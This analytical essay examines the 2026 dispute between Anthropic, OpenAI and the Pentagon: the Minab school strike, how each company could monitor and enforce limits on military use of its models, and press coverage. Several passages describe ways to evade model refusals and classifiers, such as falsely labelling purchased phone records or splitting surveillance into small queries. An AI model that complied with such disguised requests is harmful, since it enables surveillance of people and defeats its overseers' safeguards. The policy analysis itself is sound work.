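On that first day, 28 February, a missile strike on an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed an estimated 120 children. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Amodei about it in an interview that Egypt Independent dates to 30 April and that Bloomberg released in June as *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*. Amodei called the strike "a really terrible thing" and said Anthropic did not know exactly how the military had used its models, but that this was "a use case that doesn't even violate our red lines". He said that a human had made the final call, and that Anthropic had been fighting to prevent a world in which the model decides "and the human never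 sees it".

Chang pointed out that anyone could find the school's website with a search, and asked whether Claude should have spotted it. Amodei did not answer directly. According to Manson and Chang (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*, he returned to the principle that a human makes the final decision, and cited the strike as an example of why it matters.

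The Minab strike is a weak illustration because, if a human did approve it, the safeguard worked as Anthropic intended and the children died anyway. Amodei could fairly answer that mistakes would be more common without a human check, and he said he feared "100 times as much" harm from the uses Anthropic had refused. But Minab is evidence that human approval may not be enough, especially when the officer and the AI system rely on the same outdated information.

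The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) objected that Amodei could not know whether the principle had been obeyed if he did not know how the military had used the model. The objection is mostly right. Amodei did not need to know what Claude had contributed, only that a person had approved the strike. But Anthropic could not confirm that approval because it could not see the Pentagon's systems. He seems to have inferred it from how Maven normally works.

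Later reporting partly supports his belief about the final decision but suggests AI played a larger part. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who attributed the error to people working with outdated information about a site that had been part of a military base. The Decoder, drawing on a Los Angeles Times report, described an intelligence analyst's note that others had missed and systems that did not share data. By September, Bloomberg had spoken to officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), they listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with old satellite images and staffing cuts.

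Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). This does not show that Claude produced the recommendation, because Maven contains other AI tools. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

A thousand targets in a day is about one every 90 seconds. Many officers were presumably working at once and may have prepared some targets in advance, so each target could have received much longer attention. Still, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told Manson and Chang that faster targeting could reduce human approval to a "rubber stamp". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran the project that produced Maven, worried that officers would use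 the time saved to make more decisions instead of better ones, and asked whether a thousand targets would be "the right targets".

Neither Anthropic's public description of its exception nor OpenAI's published clause specifies how long an officer must spend on a target or what the officer must check. Warren asked Hegseth to explain by 20 July how the Pentagon validates AI-generated targeting information.

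## How each company could check and enforce its limits

Amodei did not know how the military had used Claude in the strikes on Iran, and Anthropic's arrangement gave him no way to find out. OpenAI said its agreement avoided this problem. The company listed four ways to enforce its limits: a safety stack it runs, classifiers it can update, staff with security clearances, and the right to end the contract. Their value depends on what each would detect, who would then act, and how much of this outsiders can confirm.

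### What Anthropic could see of Claude Gov

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs software that detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, had only some of these protections. Its monitoring tool recorded a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the tool could not block a request or change an answer.

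Suppose an analyst had asked Claude Gov to profile every resident of a city from purchased phone records. The tool might have recorded a high score, but Anthropic would not have seen the score or the prompt. Claude might have refused because of its training. If it had complied, Anthropic would probably have learned of the breach only from the Pentagon, a contractor, a whistleblower or the press.

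Anthropic could not fix a weak safeguard after delivering a Claude model either. It cannot update the delivered model, so it has to train a new one. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the testing that the new model goes through before the Pentagon uses it.

*A Tale of Three Contracts*, published by thezvi in early March and based partly on private sources, contradicts some of this. It reports that Claude Gov had classifiers that could refuse requests outright and that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. If so, Anthropic already had most of what OpenAI presented as new.

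The court's version has better support, although it rests largely on Anthropic's own declarations. Anthropic had a reason to stress how little control it had, because the government was accusing it of being able to sabotage the model. But the government had just as strong a reason to prove the opposite, and it never did. At a hearing in March, its lawyer did not dispute that Anthropic was unable to alter Claude on government systems, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. The government also conceded that it had no evidence that Anthropic could update the model without the Pentagon's consent, though it said an audit was under way. In an April filing to the D.C. Circuit, covered in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic repeated that it had no "kill switch". By August the government had backed away from its claim about hidden access. The newsletter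 may still be right that Claude Gov refused some requests because of its training, and that Anthropic's engineers helped install it.

### OpenAI's safety stack and classifiers

Altman told staff on 27 February that OpenAI would control how it built its safeguards, which models it deployed and where, Goldman reported. OpenAI wrote the next day that it would not give the Pentagon "guardrails off" models. It also said its set-up would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines, partly by running and updating classifiers.

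Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* explains that these classifiers are small models that monitor a larger one and can block some of its actions. OpenAI can improve them without retraining the main model, which is an advantage over Claude Gov's safeguards. If analysts found a wording that a classifier missed, OpenAI could update the classifier without waiting for its next release.

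A classifier works only from the information it receives, so it can enforce some limits better than others. A request to profile a whole city is fairly easy to recognise, because the data and the instruction both point to surveillance. An analyst could split the job into thousands of small questions, such as where one phone spent the night, but a classifier that tracked the whole series might still detect the surveillance.

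Limits on autonomous weapons are harder to check, because an instruction to pick the most dangerous missile launcher looks the same whether an officer reads the answer or a drone acts on it. To tell the difference, OpenAI would need to know how the military had connected the model to other systems.

Cloud deployment does not guarantee that OpenAI can see the prompts. Claude Gov also ran through outside cloud providers, and Anthropic could not read what the Pentagon typed. On a classified network, what OpenAI can see depends on the access the Pentagon grants and on whether alerts reach OpenAI staff with clearance to read them. OpenAI published no contract terms on either point and no error rates for its classifiers. It may be able to provide the independent verification it promised, but nobody outside the arrangement can check.

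### Whether the safety stack may block a lawful use

In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, wrote that the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection in OpenAI's agreement. She reasoned that it could stop a forbidden use as it happened, whereas a contract usually offers a remedy months later. But OpenAI also agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "all lawful purposes", which raises the question of which term would prevail if the safeguards blocked a lawful use.

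The published clauses do not settle this. Tillipman thought Hegseth's January memorandum suggested the Pentagon's answer, because its demand for models without "usage policy constraints" could cover technical guardrails as well as contract terms. The General Services Administration has since drafted a clause for civilian purchases that would forbid AI systems from refusing work because of a supplier's "discretionary policies".

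The same question reportedly affected the talks with Anthropic. According to thezvi, both sides cared so much about wording because they believed an "all lawful use" contract would make it illegal to build safeguards that refuse lawful requests. On that theory, which thezvi did not endorse, a company can program a model to refuse a lawful use only if the contract bans that use. OpenAI's March wording on surveillance would then justify a classifier that blocks the tracking of Americans, even if OpenAI never went to court over it. OpenAI has published no comparable wording for an autonomous weapon that the Pentagon has approved.

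Altman had told staff that the government would not force OpenAI to make a model do a task it had refused, but this assurance does not appear in the published clauses either. At another staff meeting, on 3 March, he put more weight on the Pentagon's authority. "You do not get to make operational decisions," he said, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*. He said the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's technical advice but did not want its opinion on whether a military action was a good idea. Business Today's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026), quoting CNBC, reports that he told employees who might approve of the Iran strike but not the Venezuela operation, "You don't get to weigh in on that."

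A company can leave the choice of operations to the government and still hold red lines by refusing to supply certain functions. Amodei also accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. Another remark by Altman raises more doubt about the safety stack. Tillipman quotes him as hoping that OpenAI's models would be good enough to keep the government interested "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do "whatever you want". If the Pentagon merely tolerates the safeguards, OpenAI may be able to keep them only as long as it has a technical lead.

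The Pentagon's acceptance of the safety stack is also hard to reconcile with its case against Anthropic. Michael warned in his memorandum of 2 March that Anthropic might "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic had no such power, but OpenAI had just announced a fairly similar one, since a company that updates live classifiers can start blocking requests it allowed the day before. Tillipman suggests that the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's structure because it removed the danger of a supplier disabling a model mid-operation, but the classifiers seem to bring some of that danger back. Perhaps the Pentagon trusted OpenAI more, or expected it to block very little.

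### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

Contract papers published in September 2026 show that the Pentagon wanted AI models that rarely refused requests. The Intercept obtained a version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003, that required the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security problems, defined as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate form, signed by both sides on 6 February, shows that OpenAI agreed to an expanded version with the same number.

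OpenAI denied ever accepting the phrase. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an early Pentagon draft, that OpenAI had rejected the wording, and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. The Intercept had asked the Pentagon to send final contracts and leave out drafts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft.

The government's account changed several times. The Justice Department lawyer who had confirmed that this was the signed version withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The lawyer said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, an assistant in Michael's office, then suggested that "stray voltage or wires crossing" might explain the release. He thought the document might be a draft but was not sure. He promised a full explanation and then stopped replying.

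Days later the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and promised the correct one. A Pentagon spokesman, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". No corrected document appears to be public, so the dispute remains open.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible. A draft and a final text can carry the same version number, so the signed form does not prove that OpenAI accepted this wording. But the lawyer's first answer is evidence against the company, and Bliss's denial is narrower than Evans's. A replaced amendment may no longer be "active", so Bliss could be right even if OpenAI once signed a text containing the phrase. The amendment of 27 February has a section with the same heading about mission models, but the Pentagon redacted all of the section's text.

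The phrase also sets no number, so it could mean anything from a sensible adjustment to a nearly unrestricted model. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, and a military customer would want a model that refuses less often. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". The draft was rejected, but it shows that the Pentagon asked for fewer refusals in the same month that OpenAI presented refusals as a main protection.

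### Staff with security clearances

OpenAI promised that engineers with security clearances would help the government and that similarly cleared safety and alignment researchers would be "in the loop". These employees could supply some of the information about how a model is used that classifiers lack. For example, an engineer who helps connect a model to a targeting system would probably know whether an officer reviews the model's answers.

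The February amendment confirms the engineers' role but does not confirm that they have any power to inspect. According to The Intercept, the engineers help government employees install and use the system, and OpenAI can send them to "warfighting support settings". These include combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare. An engineer who saw a breach could presumably report it only to colleagues with the right clearance, and would depend on the officers they were helping for continued access.

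OpenAI has not published how many people it will send, what they may see, or whether any of them can stop a use. The Pentagon employs more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilians, as The Intercept pointed out, so a small team could watch only a fraction of the work. A former Pentagon official doubted that even a one-star general could report a serious problem without Hegseth reassigning them. But OpenAI's staff have an employer outside the chain of command, which might make it easier for them to object.

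The amendment also has a "System Oversight" section, which the Pentagon redacted completely. It may contain the strongest evidence for OpenAI's claims, or it may have little to do with them. According to thezvi, Michael had proposed a clause in the talks with Anthropic under which the Pentagon would ensure "appropriate human oversight" of the system and keep the ability to override or disable it "as appropriate". If OpenAI's section is similar, it covers the Pentagon's own oversight of the model and gives OpenAI no right to supervise how the Pentagon uses it.

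The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section. This is weak evidence that OpenAI won better terms, because The Intercept was still waiting for the government to produce those companies' contracts for classified networks. OpenAI also said in March that the Pentagon planned a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and officials for continuing discussion. OpenAI did not claim that the group would inspect anything.

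### The right to terminate

OpenAI wrote that it could terminate the contract if the government broke it, "as with any contract". However, a supplier under an ordinary federal contract usually has to keep working during a dispute and seek money later, as Tillipman explains. OpenAI's award is an other transaction agreement, according to HigherGov, so the usual disputes law does not apply and OpenAI has whatever termination rights it negotiated. Those rights may be strong, but the published excerpts do not include them.

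Before OpenAI could use its right to terminate the contract, it would have to learn of a breach from its classifiers or staff. Its executives would then have to decide that the Pentagon had broken the contract and not merely interpreted the law differently. The Pentagon interprets the law first, and a dispute could take months or years to resolve. If OpenAI withdrew its models and a court later found no breach, the company might owe damages.

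Withdrawal would also cut off every military user, even if only one unit had broken the terms, so OpenAI would be unlikely to threaten it over a small breach. The government might also keep using a model after being told to stop. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that, if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

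Running its models in the cloud could give OpenAI a practical advantage over Anthropic, if OpenAI controls access as it says. Altman said the company would switch off its model if the government broke the rules. Anthropic could not do this with a model it had already delivered. The public would probably notice a withdrawal, even if the reason stayed classified.

### Whether the contract fixes the law at signing

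OpenAI's limits refer to laws and policies that the government can change. The company said its contract cites them "as they exist today", so the Pentagon would have to meet those standards even if the rules later became looser. When someone on X asked whether "applicable law" meant the law at signing or at the time of use, Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI replied that the company had intended "the law applicable at the time the contract is signed".

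The published text does not clearly achieve this. It gives a version date for only one document, Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "Foreign Intelligence and Surveillance Act of 1978" identify the statutes, not the versions in force in 2026. Executive Order 12333 and the "applicable DoD directives" on intelligence are cited without dates. The March wording again refers to "applicable laws" with no date.

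In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argued that OpenAI was mistaken about its own contract. They wrote that terms such as "lawful purposes" normally refer to the law at the time a party acts. Parties who want to keep the old law use a "freezing clause", which is found mainly in international investment agreements. OpenAI's published text has no such clause. Howard and Versweyveld thought it would be surprising if OpenAI had kept one private, since the company presumably published the language that best supported its case.

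Howard and Versweyveld's main precedent is *United States v. Winstar* (1996). Federal regulators had promised healthy savings banks favourable accounting treatment if they took over failing ones, and Congress later abolished that treatment. The banks' agreements required them to comply with "all applicable statutes". They read the Supreme Court's decision as holding that these words covered later changes in the law.

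This supports their reading of the text, but some of their other cases are less relevant. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), the Supreme Court held that a railway could not honour a promise of free lifetime passes after Congress had banned free passes. That ban made the law stricter, whereas OpenAI's critics fear that a looser law or policy will allow more surveillance or more autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon could still legally keep a promise to follow the older, stricter rule, and the promise would not stop Congress from passing new laws.

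*Winstar* suggests that such a promise could have some force, because the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking its agreement with the banks. But the remedy was money, and OpenAI wants to prevent certain uses, not collect damages for them. Howard and Versweyveld add that the sovereign acts doctrine, which a federal appeals court has called "inherent in every government contract", protects the government from liability when its general public acts affect its own contracts. Even an explicit freezing clause might therefore be hard to enforce.

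OpenAI's case is strongest for Directive 3000.09, which the contract cites with a date that seems to serve no purpose except to fix which version applies. Howard and Versweyveld say that the sentence merely describes the directive, but "must undergo" reads more naturally as an obligation in a contract. OpenAI's case is much weaker for Pentagon policies cited without a date. Howard and Versweyveld quote Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who said that the Pentagon can change its own policies "whenever it wants".

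If the Pentagon dropped its requirement that intelligence work involving private information have a defined foreign intelligence purpose, OpenAI's February clause would probably allow more than it did at signing. OpenAI could keep the old standard in its classifiers, but it would then block uses that the Pentagon considered lawful.

### Whether OpenAI had more guardrails

Elsewhere in the same post, OpenAI qualified its claim to have more guardrails than Anthropic, writing that the comparison was "based on what we know". According to thezvi, the two companies never discussed their terms with each other because OpenAI believed that antitrust law prevented it. OpenAI had probably not read Anthropic's contract when it made the comparison.

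| | Claude Gov, according to the court | OpenAI's agreement, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Can the company see how the military uses the model? | Not directly | Says it can verify its red lines |
| Can it block a request? | Only through the model's training | Yes, with its safety stack |
| Can it change the safeguards after delivery? | Only by supplying a new model | Yes, by updating classifiers |
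| Does the contract forbid lawful uses? | Yes, in two areas | Disputed, even after the March wording |
| What supports this account? | Findings the government did not dispute | Company statements and contract excerpts |

The U.S. District Court called the restriction on Claude Gov "a purely contractual limit", which supports OpenAI's criticism of companies that rely on usage policies. Tillipman (2026) argues that OpenAI's control over its cloud and safeguards might restrict the Pentagon more in practice than the express prohibitions Anthropic wanted. This is possible if the safety stack works as OpenAI described and the Pentagon accepts its refusals.

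But Anthropic's contract terms were broader, because they prohibited uses that the law allowed. Anthropic might also have obtained technical protections in a new contract, since thezvi reported that the negotiations covered its safety stack and engineers.

Both approaches could fail with the approved drone system that chooses its own targets. If the military used Claude in it, the Pentagon would breach Anthropic's terms, but Anthropic might never know. OpenAI's engineers might know exactly how the military was using their model in the system, but no published clause clearly forbids that use.

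## How the rival executives and the press described the two choices

Amodei sent Anthropic's staff a 1,600-word message on the night Altman announced the deal, calling OpenAI's safeguards mostly "safety theater" and many of Altman's statements "straight up lies". The Information, a technology news site, published the message on 4 March, when Anthropic and the Pentagon were talking again. By then reporters had been covering the deal for five days and disagreed about whether OpenAI had replaced Anthropic, beaten it or given way to the Pentagon.

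### Amodei's message to his staff

Amodei wrote the message within a few hours of Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the OpenAI deal. OpenAI did not publish any of its contract's clauses until the next day, so he was judging only its general approach. He probably knew that approach fairly well, because the Pentagon seems to have offered Anthropic something similar.

His main argument was technical. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* quotes his estimate that model refusals and similar safeguards are "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. He wrote that a model cannot determine whether a human will review its answer before anyone acts on it. It also cannot determine whether the records it is given belong to Americans or foreigners, or whether the customer had consent to use them or bought them "in sketchier ways". A user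 can therefore get around a refusal by describing the data falsely. An analyst with a city's phone records, for example, could claim that the phones belonged to soldiers who had agreed to be tracked during an exercise.

Amodei's percentages are a guess, and he cited no tests. But he was right that a model often lacks the facts it would need to enforce these limits. His argument is weaker against OpenAI's arrangement as a whole, because the company's cleared engineers might supply some of those facts.

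The argument also raises a problem for Anthropic. It could not see the military's prompts, so if Claude could not tell where its data came from, neither could Anthropic. Amodei's best answer would be that a written ban applies to the people who do know. The analyst knows where the phone records came from, and a military lawyer can tell the analyst that the contract forbids the job.

Amodei also wrote to his staff that the Pentagon policy requiring a human in the loop for firing weapons dated from the Biden administration, and that Hegseth could change it "unilaterally". The directive that sets this policy requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the existing protection was weaker than he described. OpenAI's contract may preserve some of the directive's testing rules, but Amodei could hardly have known that when he wrote.

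Amodei wrote that OpenAI took the deal mainly because it "cared about placating employees", whereas Anthropic "actually cared about preventing abuses", according to a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls OpenAI's Messaging Around Military Deal*. As evidence, he cited Palantir's offer to both companies of a classifier that would supposedly block certain uses. He thought Palantir had assumed that the companies' real problem was unhappy staff.

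That is evidence about Palantir's sales pitch and reveals little about OpenAI. According to The Decoder, a person who knew OpenAI's plans said the company was not working with Palantir on Pentagon projects. OpenAI had spent months considering how its employees would react to military work, which gives the accusation some support, though a company can worry about both its staff and abuse.

The charge of lying is also hard to prove. Amodei believed Altman had publicly backed Anthropic's red lines while negotiating a contract that undermined them. But Altman's memo of 26 February had tied OpenAI's limits to the law and to cloud deployment, so he did not hide that approach from his staff. His announcement is easier to criticise, because he said the Pentagon agreed with OpenAI's principles and "reflects them in law and policy", although Pentagon policy permits some weapons that choose their own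 targets. The statement was misleading, but that does not show Altman knew it was.

In the most damaging passage, Amodei wrote that "the real reasons" the administration disliked Anthropic were that it had not donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style praise", had supported AI regulation, and had been honest about subjects such as job losses. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had reportedly given $25 million to a Trump super PAC. Tangermann adds in *Dario Amodei Says Trump Is Mad* that Altman gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund.

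The donations do not explain the Pentagon's original demand, because Hegseth's January memorandum applied to every supplier. They might help explain why officials were willing to compromise with OpenAI and punish Anthropic, but Amodei offered no direct evidence of that.

Describing how the talks ended, Michael claimed in a post quoted in Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* that Anthropic wanted to stop the Pentagon "from using any *PUBLIC* database", and that Amodei "didn't have the courage to answer" when he called to discuss it. He probably meant the same disagreement as Amodei, who told his staff that the dispute came down to one phrase about "bulk acquired data". Such data can include location records from brokers, which are public only in the sense that anyone with enough money can buy them.

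Amodei ended by writing that the public and the media saw Anthropic as "the heroes". He wrote that he mainly wanted to stop Altman's account from persuading OpenAI's employees, whom he called "sort of a gullible bunch".

### The leak, the apology and OpenAI's response

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'*, reported that the insult drew a backlash from people who had broadly sympathised with Anthropic. They pointed out that many OpenAI employees had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's position. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, thought most of the memo was a correct technical explanation but called some of its statements "ill-considered".

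Others were more worried about the negotiations. On the day of the leak, Martin Peers of The Information wrote that Amodei's best hope might be a "full-throated apology", at least for the remark about praising Trump. In *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job*, Albergotti (2026) reported that before the leak, the White House had been looking for a way to calm the dispute. People familiar with the matter said the message infuriated the administration and encouraged it to carry out its threat to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

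That last claim is doubtful because Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, and the message did not leak until the afternoon of 4 March. The leak could, however, have persuaded officials not to withdraw the designation.

The message more likely ended the talks, which The Information later said it had "derailed". On the morning of 4 March, Michael had told Amodei that the two sides were "very close". After Amodei apologised the next day, Michael posted that there was "no active" negotiation with Anthropic.

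In his statement of 5 March, Amodei apologised "for the tone of the post". He wrote that the post did not reflect his "careful or considered views", that it was six days old and "out-of-date", and that Anthropic had not leaked it. Talks had resumed since he wrote it, and OpenAI had announced stronger surveillance wording, but these changes did not affect his technical argument, and he did not retract it or any other specific claim. He also did not mention the OpenAI employees he had insulted. Most of the statement was about the designation and Anthropic's wish to keep serving the military, so he was probably trying to repair relations with the government more than with OpenAI.

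Altman responded indirectly that day at a Morgan Stanley conference, saying it was "bad for society" when companies abandon their commitment to the democratic process because they dislike who is in power. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Takes Jab At Anthropic, Says 'It's Bad For Society'* (2026) treated this as criticism of Anthropic's refusal, while Nolan read it as a veiled answer to the line about "dictator-style praise".

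Altman's remark is an unfair description of the refusal. Anthropic had turned down contract terms and promised to challenge its punishment in court, and a company can do both without rejecting democracy. But Amodei had made the criticism easier to make. Although he had publicly defended two limits that would apply under any president, his private message made the dispute sound like a quarrel with the current president.

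Other people at OpenAI were more supportive of Anthropic. Connie LaRossa, who leads its US national security policy, said on 4 March that OpenAI was working to have the designation removed. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" called the designation "a massive overreaction and a dark precedent". According to thezvi, when another user argued that the designation would probably not have happened if OpenAI had stood firm with Anthropic, roon answered, "this is possible, yes".

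LaRossa also said that the terms of OpenAI's safeguards "are still being negotiated". According to The Decoder's summary, the Financial Times reported that questions about the technical safety mechanisms and specific uses would be settled during a three-month implementation period. This supports Amodei's case more than anything he wrote about Altman's character. On 28 February OpenAI had said its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, but four days later some of those guardrails were still under discussion.

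### How the press described the deal

Reporters and commentators described the deal in very different ways between 27 February and 12 March. About a dozen examples show which facts each writer considered important, but they are too few to show which description was most common.

Many reports described OpenAI as replacing a rival that the government had blacklisted. On 28 February, Bloomberg Law carried a report that OpenAI made its agreement after Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon had "implode[d]". Tom's Hardware's headline that weekend was "OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting". Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Backlash Reveals New Pitfalls in Aligning With Trump* (2026), published on 5 March, described OpenAI as stepping into a role "vacated earlier that day" by Anthropic. These accounts report the order of events correctly, but "vacated" suggests that Anthropic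 left by choice, when the president had ordered it out.

Another account, more flattering to OpenAI, was that it had won terms Anthropic could not. On 28 February, Fortune (2026) reported Altman's statement that OpenAI's agreement contained the same two limits the government had refused to accept from Anthropic. Tom's Hardware went further and wrote that the Pentagon had accepted "functionally identical conditions". On the night of the announcement, reporters had little information about the agreement beyond Altman's description.

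Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* (2026) draws on more information because OpenAI had already published its clauses. The article correctly reports that the ban on directing autonomous weapons applies where law or policy requires human control, but does not point out how much this condition narrows the ban. The headline's claim that Anthropic "couldn't" secure a safety stack relies on OpenAI's comparison with Anthropic's old contract, which does not show that Anthropic tried and failed to get one in a new contract.

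Descriptions became more critical after reporters and lawyers had studied the clauses. Field's analysis in The Verge on 2 March was headlined "How OpenAI caved to the Pentagon on AI surveillance". *Control Altman Delete*, in the newsletter NextDraft, highlighted her central claim that "the Pentagon didn't budge". The Intercept's headline on 8 March was "You're Going to Have to Trust Us". Forbes published "OpenAI Blurs Its Mass Surveillance Red Line With New Pentagon Contract" on 12 March, according to Citizen Lab's page on the article (2026). Wolfie Christl, a senior researcher at Citizen Lab, told Forbes that surveillance with purchased data becomes riskier when agencies feed the data into "opaque and often dysfunctional AI systems".

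These writers focused on what existing law allows and how little of the contract was public. They gave less weight to OpenAI's ability to block requests, which might restrict the Pentagon even where the law does not.

"Caved" is also slightly inaccurate because it implies that OpenAI had first demanded more. OpenAI had already accepted "all lawful uses" for its unclassified work, and there is no public evidence that it ever asked for the kind of ban Anthropic wanted. It is fairer to say that Altman led people to expect such a ban when he said the companies shared the same red lines.

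On 6 March, TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI cannot control Pentagon AI use, says Altman* (2026) reported that Altman told staff operational decisions belong to the military. The headline had a similar problem. Altman was saying that OpenAI could not choose among military operations, but the headline makes it sound as if he had given up the safety stack too.

Fortune's coverage changed within days as more facts became available. On 27 February, Fortune (2026) called the limits that Altman wanted "essentially the same" as Anthropic's. OpenAI then published its clauses, and by 2 March Nolan was reporting in the same magazine that the deal might leave a gap for legal but large-scale analysis of Americans' data.

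In *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, published in Fortune's newsletter on 5 March, Goldman (2026) argued that a few executives and officials held too much power over AI. She noted that both companies had loosened earlier commitments under competitive pressure. OpenAI had removed its explicit bans on military and warfare uses in 2024, and Anthropic had recently dropped a promise to hold back any new model it did not yet know how to make safe, even if its rivals did not hold back theirs. Goldman also doubted that the companies would cooperate on safety when their leaders were so hostile to each other. At a recent summit, Altman and Amodei had refused to hold hands for a group photo with the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi.

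In *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, the security expert Bruce Schneier was sceptical of both companies and the Pentagon, though he too wrote that OpenAI had "swooped in". TechRadar took its headline, *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*, from a comment that also counted "civilians in conflict zones" among the losers. The same headline described OpenAI as "filling the gap left by Anthropic".

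The two companies' terms differed, especially on purchased data about Americans, and writers who treat the companies alike can miss this. The difference hardly mattered for Iranian civilians, because both companies' surveillance limits protected Americans or people in the United States, and both companies allowed a model to suggest targets if an officer approved them. The American military was using Claude in the war with Iran while people in the United States were praising Anthropic for its refusal.

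### Whether OpenAI took work that its rival had rejected

In the simplest account, Anthropic rejected the work and OpenAI took it. The timing supports this, since Understanding AI reported that Altman's announcement came only a few hours after Trump and Hegseth broke with Anthropic. The Decoder reported that several government agencies, including the State Department, soon began replacing Anthropic's technology with OpenAI's.

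Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms but wanted to go on supplying Claude, with two exceptions. Lawfare notes that Hegseth's January memorandum brought the existing arrangement into conflict with the Pentagon's new standard. On 10 March Built In described the decision as the Pentagon's, writing that it had signed with OpenAI "after rejecting Anthropic's stricter terms". This is at least as accurate as calling it Anthropic's refusal, since the government ended the relationship and Anthropic was still offering on 5 March to provide its models "at nominal cost" during a transition.

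OpenAI had not taken over the military work by then either. On the night of 5 March, in the first week of the war, the Pentagon was still using Claude to support operations, including in Iran, a source told Axios. The government had banned Anthropic from this classified work, but OpenAI had not yet started the implementation period for its agreement to do similar work.

OpenAI amended its own 2025 agreement rather than inheriting Anthropic's contract. The Intercept asked how OpenAI could "take over the contract" without running into the same problem. That question conflates three contracts that thezvi separates: the one Anthropic signed in 2025, the new version it could not agree on with the Pentagon, and OpenAI's. Michael also wanted models from all the leading companies, so the Pentagon might well have brought OpenAI onto classified networks even if Anthropic had stayed.

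OpenAI's talks had also begun before the break. Altman and Michael were speaking by 25 February, so OpenAI did not first notice an opening on Friday evening, as "swooped in" implies. The company may still have been opportunistic, since the call came the day after Hegseth's ultimatum, when Anthropic was still negotiating and the Pentagon had an obvious reason to want an alternative.

xAI complicates the story further, because it had accepted any lawful use for classified work before OpenAI did. None of the headlines quoted here mentions xAI. A story about two feuding chief executives is easier to tell, but without xAI a reader could easily believe that OpenAI was the first company to break ranks.

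OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's standard demand, which Anthropic had refused, but its terms added the safety stack and, in March, wording on purchased data. The value of these additions is disputed. Anthropic still wanted to do the same kind of work.

### How staff and the public responded

On 27 February, hours before the Pentagon's deadline and before OpenAI had signed an agreement, Fortune reported that staff at competing AI labs had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's position. Tom's Hardware wrote that around 70 OpenAI employees had signed one open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided".

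After Anthropic sued on 9 March, employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief supporting it, Nolan (2026) reported the next day in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. OpenAI itself opposed the designation, so its employees could support the lawsuit and still think the company had been right to sign its deal. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Amazon, Nvidia and Apple, also wrote to the Pentagon expressing concern about the designation.

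Many of Anthropic's supporters wanted more than an end to its punishment. MIT Technology Review, in a passage quoted by Ftrain, argued that Anthropic had won so much support because people did not trust existing rules to prevent AI-enabled mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. That distrust was also a reason to object to OpenAI's contract.

A few people chalked this objection on the pavement outside OpenAI's headquarters on 2 March. One message read "Please no legal mass surveillance", according to *OpenAI Is Opening the Door to Government Spying*. Legal surveillance was central to the dispute. Outside Anthropic's offices, supporters chalked messages of encouragement. OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on new surveillance wording that night, after what Axios called "widespread backlash", which also included criticism from lawyers and OpenAI's own staff.

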